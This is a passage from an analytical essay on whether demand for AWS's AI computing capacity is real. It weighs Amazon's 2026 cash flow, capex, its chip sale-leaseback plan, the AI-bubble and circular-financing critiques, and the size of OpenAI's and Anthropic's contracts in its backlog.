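Still, demand seems to explain more of the shortage at AWS than supply does. Amazon has broadly kept to its public plan for power, and the stored racks amount to perhaps a month's growth, while orders have far exceeded the plan. Slow supply mainly explains why the shortage lasts so long, since Amazon can't respond quickly to demand it did not foresee two years earlier. Nobody outside Amazon can calculate how much each contributes, because that requires knowing how many megawatts customers asked for and did not get.

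Forecasters disagree about how soon supply will catch up. 龙玥 cited an April count in which about half of the American data centres due to start up in 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and only about 5 of the planned 16 gigawatts were under construction. SemiAnalysis was far more optimistic in *Datacenters 2027*, published four days before the podcast, and expected the industry to add 43 gigawatts in 2027 (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026). The investor Brad Gerstner had called this too aggressive and guessed about 25 gigawatts.

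Ontiveros and colleagues replied that just 40 campuses, all due in 2027 and most of them more than half finished, totaled over 24 gigawatts. Their list also included hundreds of other sites in advanced construction. SemiAnalysis sells this data, so it has an interest in defending it, but a list of half-built campuses is much better evidence than a hunch. A half-finished campus can still open late, especially where electricians are scarce.

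If they are right, the shortage could move from power to chips during 2027. Keeping racks in warehouses would then look like good planning by Amazon, because its competitors would be struggling to buy them.

AWS has also found ways to open capacity sooner. At its re:Invent conference on 3 December, it said it could now bring a new data-centre room into service in about a year instead of about 30 months, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One Year*. Factories do about half of the electrical and mechanical assembly while builders work on the site. AWS also said it was gaining 750 megawatts of usable capacity a year at existing facilities by routing power and placing servers more efficiently. That is more than twice the estimate above of the power the stored racks would need, although the spare power may not be where Amazon wants to install them.

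The shorter building time matters most for 2028. On a 30-month schedule, Amazon would already have had to start building nearly everything it could sell that year. A room started in the autumn of 2027 could still open in time if building takes 12 months and the site has electricity, though prefabrication doesn't bring power to the site any sooner.

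## The view that demand is real but costs too much to meet

People who hold this view accept that the orders are real but doubt that shareholders will get enough money back, or get it soon enough. An investor can therefore believe Jassy's remark and still sell Amazon's shares.

The clearest sign of this view came with Amazon's results on 29 October, six days after the podcast. The shares fell even though AWS's growth had sped up and Amazon's backlog had reached $578 billion, up from $496 billion three months earlier.

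### The fall on 29 October

Amazon's shares kept falling through the evening. *Amazon's eye-watering spending is overshadowing growth* (Nusca, 2026) reported an initial drop of 5% in after-hours trading. The Associated Press's first story, published by ABC News as *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026), put the fall at more than 6%. The agency's later version, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), put it at 7%.

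东方财富网's *亚马逊财报会：高昂AI开支吓退市场* (2026) put the fall in Amazon's shares at 7.3% and linked it to the company's statement, on the earnings call, that capex would rise significantly in 2027. The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. The shares had already fallen by more than 6% when the Associated Press wrote its first story, before the call, so most of the fall must have been a reaction to the results themselves.

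The fall was also temporary. If the shares were still near their late-October price of about $250 just before the results, a 7% fall took them to about $233. By early December they were at about $255.

### Where the cash went

Amazon's free cash flow worried investors because it had gone from comfortably positive to deeply negative in a year. *Amazon.com Announces Third Quarter Results* (2026) gives the figures for cash from operations and free cash flow. The purchases in the middle row are the difference between them.

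| 12 months to 30 September, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 130.7 | 168.3 | +37.6 |
| Net purchases of property and equipment | 115.9 | 210.7 | +94.8 |
| Free cash flow | 14.8 | −42.4 | −57.2 |

Amazon's cash from operations grew by 29%, but its purchases of property and equipment grew by 82%. This spending rose by about $2.50 for every extra dollar that operations brought in.

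The $42.4 billion covers twelve months, although some headlines made it look like one quarter's loss. Three months earlier, the twelve-month figure was −$7.6 billion, according to 龙玥. Because the third quarter of 2026 replaced the third quarter of 2025 in the total, Amazon's cash flow for that quarter was about $35 billion lower than a year earlier.

Reports differ slightly on how much Amazon spent in the quarter. 鲍 gave capex of $75.9 billion, while Parekh (2026), in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI*, gave $77 billion. Both are probably right. When Amazon calculates free cash flow, it subtracts what it received from equipment sales and incentives from its purchases, and only the lower figure seems to reflect that subtraction.

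Either figure is high for a company that still plans to spend about $220 billion this year. Adding $75.9 billion to the $96.3 billion Amazon spent in the first half gives about $172 billion, which leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, over a third less than in the third. Either third-quarter spending was unusually high or Amazon will exceed its plan. Paying early for Nvidia racks may have contributed, but the $8 billion worth that Amazon expected in August and September is only about a tenth of the quarter's capex.

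Amazon's profits look much stronger than its cash flow. Its operating margin reached a record 13.9% in the same quarter, because accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years it is in use. If Amazon buys $60 billion of servers that last six years, it pays the $60 billion right away, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year. Investors who look mainly at cash see the cost of the buildout much sooner than those who look at profit.

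### Two more years of negative cash flow

Amazon gave no figure for 2027, saying only that capex would rise meaningfully. If it rises by 20%, to $264 billion, cash from operations would have to be 57% higher than in the year to September to cover it.

In 龙玥's account of the September staff meeting, AWS finance chief John Felton jokingly congratulated Kalyanaraman, the head of infrastructure, on turning Amazon's free cash flow negative. Kalyanaraman replied that it would stay negative for the next couple of years or so.

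The summary above 龙玥's article credits this forecast to Felton, but the article itself credits Kalyanaraman. The difference matters a little because a finance chief's forecast of cash flow would be more credible than an engineer's, though Kalyanaraman knows the building schedule as well as anyone.

*AWS CFO：AI基础设施投入可持续* (DoNews, 2026) reports that Felton said publicly on 16 October that spending on AI was sustainable, although it is a short item written by an AI model and may not reflect his exact words. His joke is compatible with that statement, because a company can run a cash deficit for years if the investments pay off and lenders are willing to wait.

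### Advertising, shops and the profit forecast

Cash was only one of the things that disappointed investors that evening. The rest had little to do with AI:

- Revenue was $201.9 billion, when analysts had expected $202.2 billion. Earnings per share were $1.89, against an expected $1.97.
- Advertising revenue grew by about 12% and missed expectations.
- Sales at Amazon's online stores rose by only 2%, the slowest growth in more than three years.
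- Amazon forecast an operating profit of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion for the fourth quarter, as reported in Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). This was more than the $25 billion of a year earlier but, according to Nusca, below analysts' estimates.

Some of this weakness is due to the timing of Prime Day, Amazon's big sales event, which took place in the third quarter in 2025 but moved to the second quarter in most large countries in 2026. Amazon said its total sales growth would otherwise have been about four percentage points higher. It also expected advertising growth to return to nearly 20% in the fourth quarter, according to 东方财富网. Net income fell partly because the previous year's figure included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Amazon's stake in the AI company Anthropic.

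Analysts already knew about Prime Day and the Anthropic gains, so their forecasts are a better benchmark than the previous year's results. Revenue was 0.1% below those forecasts and earnings per share were 4% below. These misses seem too small to explain a 7% fall on their own. The profit forecast may account for a good part of it, and concerns about cash probably account for the rest.

None of these causes is much evidence for or against AWS being sold out. AWS was the part of Amazon that beat expectations, and the backlog grew by $82 billion in three months, so investors who doubted the orders would have had less reason to sell on 29 October than the day before.

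### How the other hyperscalers fared

Amazon was the last of the four big hyperscalers to report that week, and investors were already nervous. Yildirim (2026) compared the four companies' cash flow and share prices in *Amazon's $42.4 Billion Cash Burn Delivers Final Blow In a Rough Week*. The spending plans below come from 智东西's *“恭喜你把现金流搞成负的！”* (2026), published on 20 October, before any of the four had reported.

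| Company | Capex planned for 2026 | Free cash flow reported | Shares after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$42.4 billion | down about 7% after hours |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.07 billion | down 12% on the day |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | positive | up |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | −$2.12 billion | down over 2% in early trading |

Alphabet's cash figure covers a single quarter, and Meta's probably does too, so neither is directly comparable with Amazon's.

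At first sight, the table strongly supports the worry about cash. Microsoft was the only company with positive free cash flow and the only one whose shares rose. Microsoft also planned to spend more than Meta, so investors don't seem to have objected to large budgets in themselves. Parekh thought investors had rewarded Microsoft for being more restrained.

But besides negative cash flow, Alphabet and Amazon both reported strong cloud growth and disappointing advertising, and Alphabet's overall growth was also weaker than analysts had expected. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of negative cash flow from that of disappointing advertising. Alphabet's shares also fell further than Amazon's, so the size of the cash deficit can't be the whole explanation.

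### Borrowing against the chips

A company that spends more than it earns has to use its savings, borrow, or sell assets or shares. Parekh expects investors to keep arguing about how much the big cloud companies will rely on outside money from lenders or new shareholders.

On 2 October, three weeks before the podcast, the Financial Times reported that Amazon was discussing an unusual way to raise some. KSL's *Amazon seeks to offload $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors*, a Reuters summary of that report, described a deal that would work roughly as follows:

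1. Amazon creates a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own the chips.
2. The vehicle raises money from outside investors, mainly by issuing debt. Investors can also buy an equity stake of up to 10%.
3. Amazon transfers about $8 billion worth of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to the vehicle.
4. Amazon leases the chips back and carries on using them in the same data centres.

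Amazon would benefit because the chips, and the debt that pays for them, would no longer appear on its balance sheet. Deutscher (2026) explained in *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back* that this would improve Amazon's debt-to-equity ratio, which affects its credit rating and therefore its borrowing costs.

The deal resembles a loan. Suppose Amazon sells chips for $8 billion and leases them back for $2 billion a year over five years. It pays $10 billion in total, and the extra $2 billion is the investors' return. Free cash flow could still look better at first, because Amazon's measure counts money from selling equipment and the lease payments come later. If accountants treated the deal as a loan, the $8 billion wouldn't count towards free cash flow.

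The length of the lease would determine who takes the loss if the chips fall in value quickly. Amazon could hand back old chips at the end of a short lease and leave the investors with the loss, but if the lease lasted as long as the chips, Amazon would bear nearly all the risk, much as if it had never sold them.

The $8 billion plan looks like a test of a method that Amazon could repeat on a larger scale, not a sign that the company is running out of money. The sum is less than a fifth of Amazon's twelve-month cash deficit, and its operations bring in that much in about two and a half weeks. Deutscher estimated that the deal would cover between 114,000 and 133,000 devices with two GPUs each. Those GPUs would equal about an eighth of the 2 million additional GPUs that Amazon agreed in August to buy from Nvidia by the end of 2028.

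Other technology companies already use similar arrangements heavily. Deutscher cited a Wall Street Journal estimate that nine of them, including Amazon and Google, have $3 trillion in obligations that don't appear on their balance sheets, much of it for AI infrastructure. An investor who looks only at capex and reported debt will therefore underestimate how much these companies have promised to pay.

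Amazon's planned sales of Trainium outside AWS could also raise cash, because selling a chip brings in money at once, while renting it out brings in money over several years. But Amazon gets only a limited supply of chips from its manufacturers, so every Trainium it sells is one that AWS can't rent out.

### Jassy's reply

Jassy doesn't dispute the cash figures. 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (2026) reports that on the podcast he accepted that growing this fast hurts free cash flow in the early years, but expected very good returns once everything was running. According to 鲍, he called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity on the October earnings call and said Amazon could afford the plan.

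His argument about timing is sound but incomplete. The table shows free cash flow for two versions of a hypothetical company with no other business. In the profitable version, every $100 it invests brings in $30 a year for the next five years, or $150 in total. In the loss-making version, every $100 brings in $18 a year, or $90 in total. Each version invests $100 in the first year and then either keeps to that amount or invests 50% more each year.

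| Year | Profitable, steady spending | Profitable, spending up 50% a year | Loss-making, spending up 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | −70 | −120 | −132 |
| 3 | −40 | −150 | −180 |
| 4 | −10 | −195 | −252 |
| 5 | +20 | −263 | −360 |
| 6 | +50 | −364 | −522 |

The companies in the second and third columns make the same profitable investments, but the faster-growing one loses more cash every year. If spending grows at a steady rate, free cash flow stays negative as long as that rate exceeds the annual return on the investments, about 15% here. Amazon's purchases grew 82% in a year, and hardly any business earns a return that high. Without the cash from its older businesses, Amazon's free cash flow would be negative even if the AI investments were excellent.

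If the profitable, growing company stopped raising its spending after year 6, its cash flow would turn positive in year 8. The guidance for 2027 matters to shareholders because each further increase in spending delays when they can see whether the investments worked.

Good and bad investments produce quite similar cash flow in their first few years. Amazon's negative free cash flow therefore doesn't show that the company is wasting its money, but Jassy's explanation would sound equally convincing if it were.

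Profit margins are a better clue. AWS's operating margin was 38.7% in the third quarter, up from about 35% a year earlier, despite higher depreciation. But according to 东方财富网's summary of the call, Amazon's managers said that AI earns a lower margin than the older cloud business and would put pressure on AWS's margin. This is consistent with Jassy's point that AI margins are improving quickly. As AI becomes a larger part of AWS, the company may need considerably more revenue to earn the same profit.

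Analysts disagreed about whether meeting the demand was worth the cost. KeyBanc had thought so in July, while Thill found the October results mostly weak. Parekh sided with Jassy, writing, "If you don't invest, you're losing the long-term game." He argued that customers of all three big cloud companies couldn't get enough computing capacity.

Parekh's argument is a good reason for Amazon to spend, since customers it turns away can go to Microsoft or Google. But Microsoft and Google have the same reason to spend, and if all three build as fast as they can, none necessarily gains on the others. Competition could push prices down once the shortage ends, and much of the benefit would go to customers instead of the shareholders who paid for the data centres.

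## The view that the bookings are part of an AI bubble

Sceptics can accept everything Jassy said about the bookings and still expect trouble for Amazon. In their view, AWS has sold much of its capacity to two AI labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, which lose money and pay partly with cash from Amazon and its rivals. The bookings would then reflect how much investors are willing to put into the labs, and could disappear if investors stopped funding them.

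The technology writer Ed Zitron has made this case at the greatest length, in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. His main essay came out on 4 August, eleven weeks before the podcast, so he was writing about the same spending but not answering Jassy's remark.

### Two customers

Zitron (2026), in *The AI Demand Bubble*, relied on bank analysts' estimates because he thought the big cloud companies disclosed too little about their AI revenue. His argument about Amazon runs roughly as follows:

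1. OpenAI and Anthropic provide about 73% of AWS's AI revenue.
2. All other customers together will pay AWS only about $8.5 billion for AI in 2026, a year in which Amazon plans $220 billion of capex.
3. Both labs lose money, so they can pay their bills only while investors keep funding them.
4. Amazon is therefore building mainly for two customers that can't afford what they have ordered, and most of the spending will be wasted if they fail.

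The revenue estimates come from Barclays. Zitron gave some of them only as ratios, so the split between customers is approximate for 2025 and 2028.

| $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS revenue from AI | 9.6 | 31.6 | about 75 |
| of which OpenAI and Anthropic | 5.5 | 23.1 | about 56 |
| of which everyone else | 4.1 | 8.5 | about 19 |
| Amazon's capex | 131.8 | 220 (planned) | no figure |

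Comparing $8.5 billion with $220 billion is a poor test, because the $220 billion includes Amazon's warehouses, and servers that Amazon buys late in 2026 will earn most of their revenue between 2027 and 2031. The small cloud company with 100 racks would have failed the same test in 2028, when it spent $900 million and earned nothing from the lab, even though its contract covered the cost.

Zitron also made a fairer comparison over several years. He expected Amazon to have spent over $650 billion on AI by 2028 and earned about $171 billion in AI revenue. This comparison still ends too early, because the five-year contracts for machines installed in 2027 and 2028 will have barely begun. But it shows how much of the return depends on customers paying after 2028.

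Barclays estimates that the two labs account for only 13% of AWS's total revenue this year and 18% next year, so the 73% figure is not a share of AWS's whole business. Zitron cited the estimate in an interview that the marketing news site PPC Land reported. It fits the table, since AWS is on course for roughly $175 billion of revenue in 2026.

In *Don't Look Up*, published on Where's Your Ed At, Zitron combined the Barclays figure with a UBS estimate that AI makes up 26% of AWS's revenue this year. Multiplying the two would put the labs' share at 19%, which is 50% higher than Barclays' own figure. The banks evidently define AI revenue differently, so their percentages shouldn't be combined.

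Zitron also overstates how much of AWS's growth comes from the labs, writing that they account for the vast majority of growth at the big cloud companies. On Barclays' figures, the labs' payments to AWS rise by about $17.6 billion between 2025 and 2026, while AWS's run rate grew by about $52 billion in the year to September. The labs therefore account for about a third of AWS's growth, and without them it would still have grown by roughly a quarter.

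His argument is stronger for Microsoft and Google. He told the same interviewer that OpenAI alone produced 69% of the growth in Microsoft's main cloud division in 2025, and UBS expects the two labs to provide 48% of Google Cloud's revenue in 2027.

Zitron then argues that if other companies wanted AI computing, their spending would appear in these estimates. But when capacity is sold out, revenue comes only from the companies that got machines, so the estimates leave out some companies that wanted them. According to 虎嗅网, Jassy said on the podcast that AI labs will pay a very high premium for power and chips, so they can easily outbid an insurer or a retailer.

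Even so, Zitron is right that nobody else is buying on a similar scale. He wants to see several other customers spending billions of dollars each, which is reasonable to ask before concluding that demand is broad. Barclays expects spending by everyone else to double in 2026 and then more than double again by 2028, but the two labs would still account for about three-quarters of the total.

### Circular financing

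A simple version of circular financing works like this:

1. A cloud company buys $10 worth of shares in an AI lab.
2. The lab signs a three-year contract for $30 worth of computing. The cloud company adds $30 to its backlog and tells investors that demand is strong.
3. In the first year, the lab pays $10 for computing, using the money from the share sale. The cloud company records $10 of revenue.
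4. The lab has to find the other $20 from its own customers or from other investors.

If the first year's computing costs $6 to supply, the cloud company reports a profit of $4, although it has paid out $16 and received $10. It also owns shares in the lab, which could turn out to be worth far more than $10 or nothing.

Amazon's free cash flow also looks better than it should, because the company's measure leaves out the money it spends on the lab's shares but includes the money that comes back as payments from the lab.

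None of this is necessarily improper. The cloud company gains a real customer if the lab finds the $20. Otherwise, two-thirds of the contract was never real demand, and the supplier funded the remaining third itself.

Amazon's deals are large enough to make the charge serious. Zitron counted $50 billion for OpenAI and $5 billion for Anthropic in 2026, more than twice the $23 billion that Barclays expects the two labs to pay AWS this year. In principle, Amazon could have funded all of that revenue itself. Amazon's free cash flow of negative $42.4 billion excludes the $55 billion, so investors who look only at free cash flow will miss it.

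But the labs also have plenty of money from other sources. Zitron's *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie*, published in Where's Your Ed At, puts their total fundraising at over $252 billion, of which $78 billion came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. So about 69% came from other investors, and the labs have revenue from customers as well. Those investors could be making a mistake, but when the labs spend that money on cloud services, the cloud companies aren't getting their own money back.

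Zitron argued in the same essay that Anthropic could never have become a big cloud customer without early investments of $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google. That may well be true, but early investors always hope to make a company bigger than it would otherwise have been. The value of a booking for 2028 depends on who is paying Anthropic by then, rather than on how its demand began.

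The investments can also inflate Amazon's profits. When a lab's valuation rises, Amazon records a gain on its shares, and Zitron complained that such gains had swollen the $53.4 billion profit Amazon had just reported. He added in *AI's Circular Psychosis*, published in Where's Your Ed At, that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are too large for either company to sell completely. These gains are a good reason to ignore Amazon's net income when judging the AI boom, but they don't affect AWS's revenue or operating margin, which exclude them.

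### Jassy's replies

Jassy has defended Amazon's spending several times in 2026, mostly by pointing to orders, but the accusation of circular financing is about where the customers get their money. According to 华尔街见闻, he said on the podcast that Amazon was leaving a meaningful amount of demand unmet even with $220 billion of spending. He also said that most server agreements last five years and usually break even after three.

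His main reassurance was that Amazon orders servers much later than buildings, so if demand disappeared, it could leave a building empty and avoid buying the servers, which are the largest cost. This is a real safeguard because Amazon could use the building later.

But Amazon has recently weakened that safeguard. It now pays for some Nvidia racks before its data centres have the power to run them, and in August it agreed to buy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2028. Unless it can cancel those orders, it is less free to stop buying than Jassy's description suggests.

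In 虎嗅网's version of the conversation, Jassy said that Anthropic has long worked with Amazon through Bedrock and Trainium, and that OpenAI has put its models on Bedrock and promised to buy several gigawatts of Trainium computing. This explains why Amazon wants both companies as partners, but it doesn't do much to answer Zitron, who accepts that the labs use the machines and doubts that they can keep paying for them.

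Evidence from Bedrock would make a better reply. According to SemiAnalysis, AWS's operating margin rose by about two percentage points in one quarter early in 2026, mainly because customers were spending more on Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock. Those customers are paying to use AI, so their money comes from outside the financing loop between Amazon and the labs. Some are probably startups living on venture capital, but circular financing can't explain why a bank or a retailer pays for Claude.

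### The estimate of $200 billion in warehouses

On 22 September, a month before the podcast, Zitron argued in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) that Nvidia's growth came almost entirely from "speculative purchases" by hyperscalers and neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips). He thought buyers would take years to install the chips they had bought, and estimated that over $200 billion worth were sitting in warehouses.

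Microsoft was his main example. Working with the Guardian, he had found in August that the company had about 2.2 million AI chips. He calculated that they were worth around $50 billion and used just under two gigawatts. In September, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had about 12 gigawatts of capacity, of which only about two were for AI chips.

Zitron concluded that Microsoft had misled people about the size of its AI buildout and that most of its GPUs were still in storage. His investigation and Bloomberg's report gave similar figures for Microsoft's AI capacity, so two gigawatts is probably about right. But a small AI capacity doesn't show how many uninstalled chips Microsoft owns. The company could also have used most of its electricity for ordinary servers, and a Microsoft infrastructure expert told Bloomberg that AI tools increasingly need those too.

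Four weeks later, Eugene Kim's report on Amazon's stored racks confirmed part of what Zitron had said, that a hyperscaler was paying for chips before it had anywhere to plug them in. But the amounts were much smaller. Amazon expected to receive about $11 billion worth of racks from August to October, and even if it had stored all of them, 17 more companies would have had to do the same to reach $200 billion. Amazon is already the largest operator of data centres in America, so Zitron's estimate looks too high.

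Even if there were a $200 billion stockpile of idle chips, they wouldn't necessarily stay idle for years. At Microsoft's ratio of $50 billion for two gigawatts, they would need about eight gigawatts of power. SemiAnalysis expects the industry to add 43 gigawatts in 2027, and at that rate adding eight would take about ten weeks. At Brad Gerstner's lower guess of 25 gigawatts, it would take about four months.

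Zitron doubts that companies are building nearly that much. In March, seven months before the podcast, he wrote in *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, published in Where's Your Ed At, that only a third of announced American data centres were in active development. He thought even that figure was too high. He argued that filling them would take over a trillion dollars' worth of GPUs, while lenders had made only $178.5 billion of data-centre debt deals in the previous year.

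That calculation leaves out operating cash flow, the industry's main source of money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent more than $400 billion on capex in 2025, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), and until this year their combined operating cash flow was larger than their capex. Debt deals are therefore a poor guide to how much they can build. The companies also don't need to buy GPUs for a site until it is nearly finished.

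SemiAnalysis criticised such counts more generally, blaming the popular claim that half of 2026's American data centres were late on forecasters who took every announcement at face value. Zitron makes a similar mistake when he treats announced projects that nobody is building as evidence that the boom is failing. Many were probably never serious, so the share of announced projects under construction is less informative than the number of gigawatts being built. Ontiveros and colleagues counted about 60 gigawatts under construction, and most of the 40 campuses they highlighted for 2027 already had outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place.

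A shortage of electricity explains the stored chips much better than weak demand does. If AWS lacked customers, Amazon would have little reason to keep taking $3 billion worth of racks a month, and GPU rents should have fallen. But rents rose, and Amazon blamed a lack of power in its own emails.

However, high rents don't show whether there is a bubble, because a lab spending investors' money pushes them up just as much as one spending its own profits.

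### Why a shortage can inflate orders

Another sceptical argument applies even if no one is short of money. Customers who expect a shortage order early, order more than they need, or order from several suppliers in case one fails to deliver. These orders make the shortage look worse than it is, which encourages more customers to do the same.

Suppose an AI lab needs 100 racks in 2028 but expects each cloud company to deliver only two-thirds of what it promises, so it reserves 150. If the cloud companies deliver everything, the lab has 50 racks it doesn't need, which the industry had counted as demand.

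How much extra capacity a customer reserves depends on the price. Suppose a rack costs $4 million a year, and a lab would lose $10 million a year in sales if it lacked a rack it needed. An extra rack is then worth reserving if the chance of needing it is above 40%. At $8 million a rack, the chance would have to be above 80%. High rents therefore discourage excess orders if customers have to pay for what they reserve.

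Amazon behaves this way itself when it takes Nvidia racks early for fear of losing them. But SecurityDog and 龙玥 both gave that explanation for Amazon's own purchases, not for customers' contracts with AWS. Zitron and Marcus don't base their cases on inflated cloud orders either, although the argument would help them. Zitron came closest in March, when he warned that clearing the computing bottleneck would produce a sudden glut, but he was worried about supply arriving all at once, not about customers ordering too much.

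The argument about duplicate orders probably applies more to the demand Jassy described in July than to the capacity he called sold in October. A lab can ask three cloud companies for the same machines at no cost, but if it signs five-year contracts with all three, it has to pay all three.

Contracts don't prevent smaller excesses, such as a lab reserving 20% more capacity than it expects to use. The AI startups that quietly tried to rent out spare machines in November may have over-ordered in this way. So far the surplus has been too small to lower rents, but inflated orders are hard to detect during a shortage because customers who can't get everything they ordered have nothing to spare.

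### When the money runs out

Zitron's next relevant essay, *Running Dry* (2026), came out on 3 November, eleven days after the podcast. Its argument is about funding and doesn't begin with Jassy's bookings. Zitron wrote that the boom will end when data-centre debt becomes hard to raise and AI startups can no longer count on venture capital, and he thought this was already starting to happen.

His main evidence was OpenAI's latest fundraising. The company had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion after large investors showed little interest. Microsoft recorded nearly that much revenue from OpenAI, $10 billion, in its latest quarter. Investors had also lowered the valuation they expected at Anthropic's flotation from $2 trillion or more to about $1.5 trillion.

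These are signs that investors have become pickier, but they don't show that OpenAI is running out of money. By Zitron's own account, OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March and has since received $30 billion from SoftBank and $35 billion from Amazon. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is also well above the $852 billion it had in March. Amazon's investment is awkward, though, because OpenAI is one of the customers whose orders Amazon cites to justify its spending.

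Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of generative AI, thinks the labs all use similar methods, so none can stay ahead for long and competition keeps their prices low. If the labs can't profit from the chips they use, they can't keep buying more indefinitely.

In June, four months before the podcast, Marcus applied the same reasoning to the hyperscalers, warning that they might end up with high costs, fierce competition and thin margins (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, Fortune). The comparison with airlines suits the sold-out claim because an airline can sell every seat on a plane and still lose money. But it doesn't yet describe AWS, whose operating margin was almost 39% in the third quarter.

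Marcus returned to the subject twice in November, without mentioning Jassy or AWS. On 13 November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed to be popping. Over six months, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29%, Oracle's 35% and those of CoreWeave, a large neocloud, 54%. He was especially worried that many AI companies relied on financing from Nvidia. Colette Kress had just replaced Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, on an interim basis, and seemed less likely to make such deals.

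Three days later, in *Game over, man?* (2026), he added that circular financing had always made it "hard to tell what was really happening". That criticism is fair and applies to Amazon as long as the company doesn't say how much of its backlog comes from businesses it has invested in. Nvidia's role matters less to AWS than to the neoclouds, because Amazon pays for most of its construction with its own cash. But AWS would still suffer if a lab lost Nvidia's support and couldn't pay.

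The share prices are weaker evidence than Marcus suggests. Nvidia lost its chief executive, which would have hurt its shares even if demand for chips hadn't changed. Amazon's shares were slightly higher in early December than before the podcast, and GPU rents were still rising. Marcus has also been predicting a financial disappointment since August 2023, and he admitted in the first of the November posts that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

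Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, gave a more restrained version of the sceptics' worry in a paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September. He estimated that AI construction in the United States would average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

He warned that the new ways of financing it add debt, hide some of what companies owe and leave investors dependent on a few tenants. If AWS has let a data centre to a lab for five years, the investors who paid for the building need the lab to survive and someone to want the space when the lease ends.

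## Who has bought the capacity, and can they pay?

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably account for a little over two-fifths of AWS's backlog. Anthropic looks able to pay for its capacity in the years Jassy mentioned, mainly because investors have given it so much cash. OpenAI has promised more money to AWS than Anthropic did, and has published much less about its finances.

### How the backlog grew

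AWS's backlog nearly tripled in a year, and most of the rise came in the three quarters when the two labs signed large contracts.

| End of | Backlog | Rise in the quarter | Large lab contract signed in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $200 billion | about $5 billion | none known |
| December 2025 | $244 billion | $44 billion | OpenAI, $38 billion |
| March 2026 | $364 billion | $120 billion | OpenAI, a further $100 billion |
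| June 2026 | $496 billion | $132 billion | Anthropic, over $100 billion |
| September 2026 | $578 billion | $82 billion | not known |

Most of these figures come from Amazon's earnings calls. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, Jassy said the $200 billion excluded several October 2025 deals, which together exceeded AWS's total deal volume for the third quarter. The December figure is from CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*, the June figure is from Tunguz, and the latest is from 鲍.

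The March figure is the best documented, because it appears in Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report that American companies file with their regulator. It covers contracts, mainly with AWS, that originally ran for more than a year. They had an average of 5.5 years left, but the filing doesn't split the total by year. The average has probably lengthened since, because Anthropic's new contract runs for ten years.

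### What $578 billion would cover

At the current run rate of $184 billion, the backlog equals about 3.1 years of AWS revenue. But Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, so it is more useful to compare the backlog with future revenue.

The table starts from the three quarters reported so far, including the $37.6 billion for January to March in MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. It then assumes year-over-year growth of exactly 40%.

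| Period | AWS revenue, $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2026 | 125.8 | reported |
| October to December 2026 | 49.8 | 40% growth |
| 2027 | 245.9 | 40% growth |
| 2028 | 344.3 | 40% growth |

AWS would earn about $640 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2028. The backlog equals 90% of that, but this does not necessarily mean that AWS has already sold nearly everything it expects to sell by then.

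That would be wrong, because many of the contracts run well past 2028. If customers used up the $578 billion evenly over 5.5 years, AWS would earn about $105 billion a year from it, or $237 billion by the end of 2028. That is 37% of the $640 billion. The rest would have to come from on-demand customers, short contracts, customers who use more than they promised, and contracts not yet signed.

The 37% is only a rough guide. Large contracts that start slowly would lower it, and contracts with only a year or two left would raise it. The figure still means AWS has to find a lot more revenue to meet Jassy's forecast. That doesn't contradict him, because he said only that the large blocks were mostly sold.

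### What the two labs have promised

OpenAI's contracts with AWS total $138 billion. The companies announced the first, for $38 billion, in November 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 they added $100 billion over eight years. Amazon said in that quarter's results that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027.

Anthropic signed its new contract in April and said it would spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and secure up to five gigawatts of new capacity. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the company's later listing documents show that it must pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion, Google $121.3 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. However, it pays only as the cloud companies deliver that capacity.

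Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is a much firmer commitment than the five gigawatts. If OpenAI used two gigawatts for all eight years, its $100 billion would come to about $6.3 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, Anthropic's minimum would buy about 1.8 gigawatts for ten years. The two contracts may price capacity differently, but Anthropic has probably guaranteed payment for well under half of the announced five gigawatts.

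Amazon doesn't list the contracts in its backlog, but the timing strongly suggests that it includes both labs' contracts. The backlog rose by $120 billion in the quarter when OpenAI added its $100 billion. According to Belcourt's summary of the April earnings call, the March figure excluded Anthropic's new contract. The backlog rose by another $132 billion in the following quarter. Without the labs, Amazon would have needed two other customers of similar size to produce these increases.

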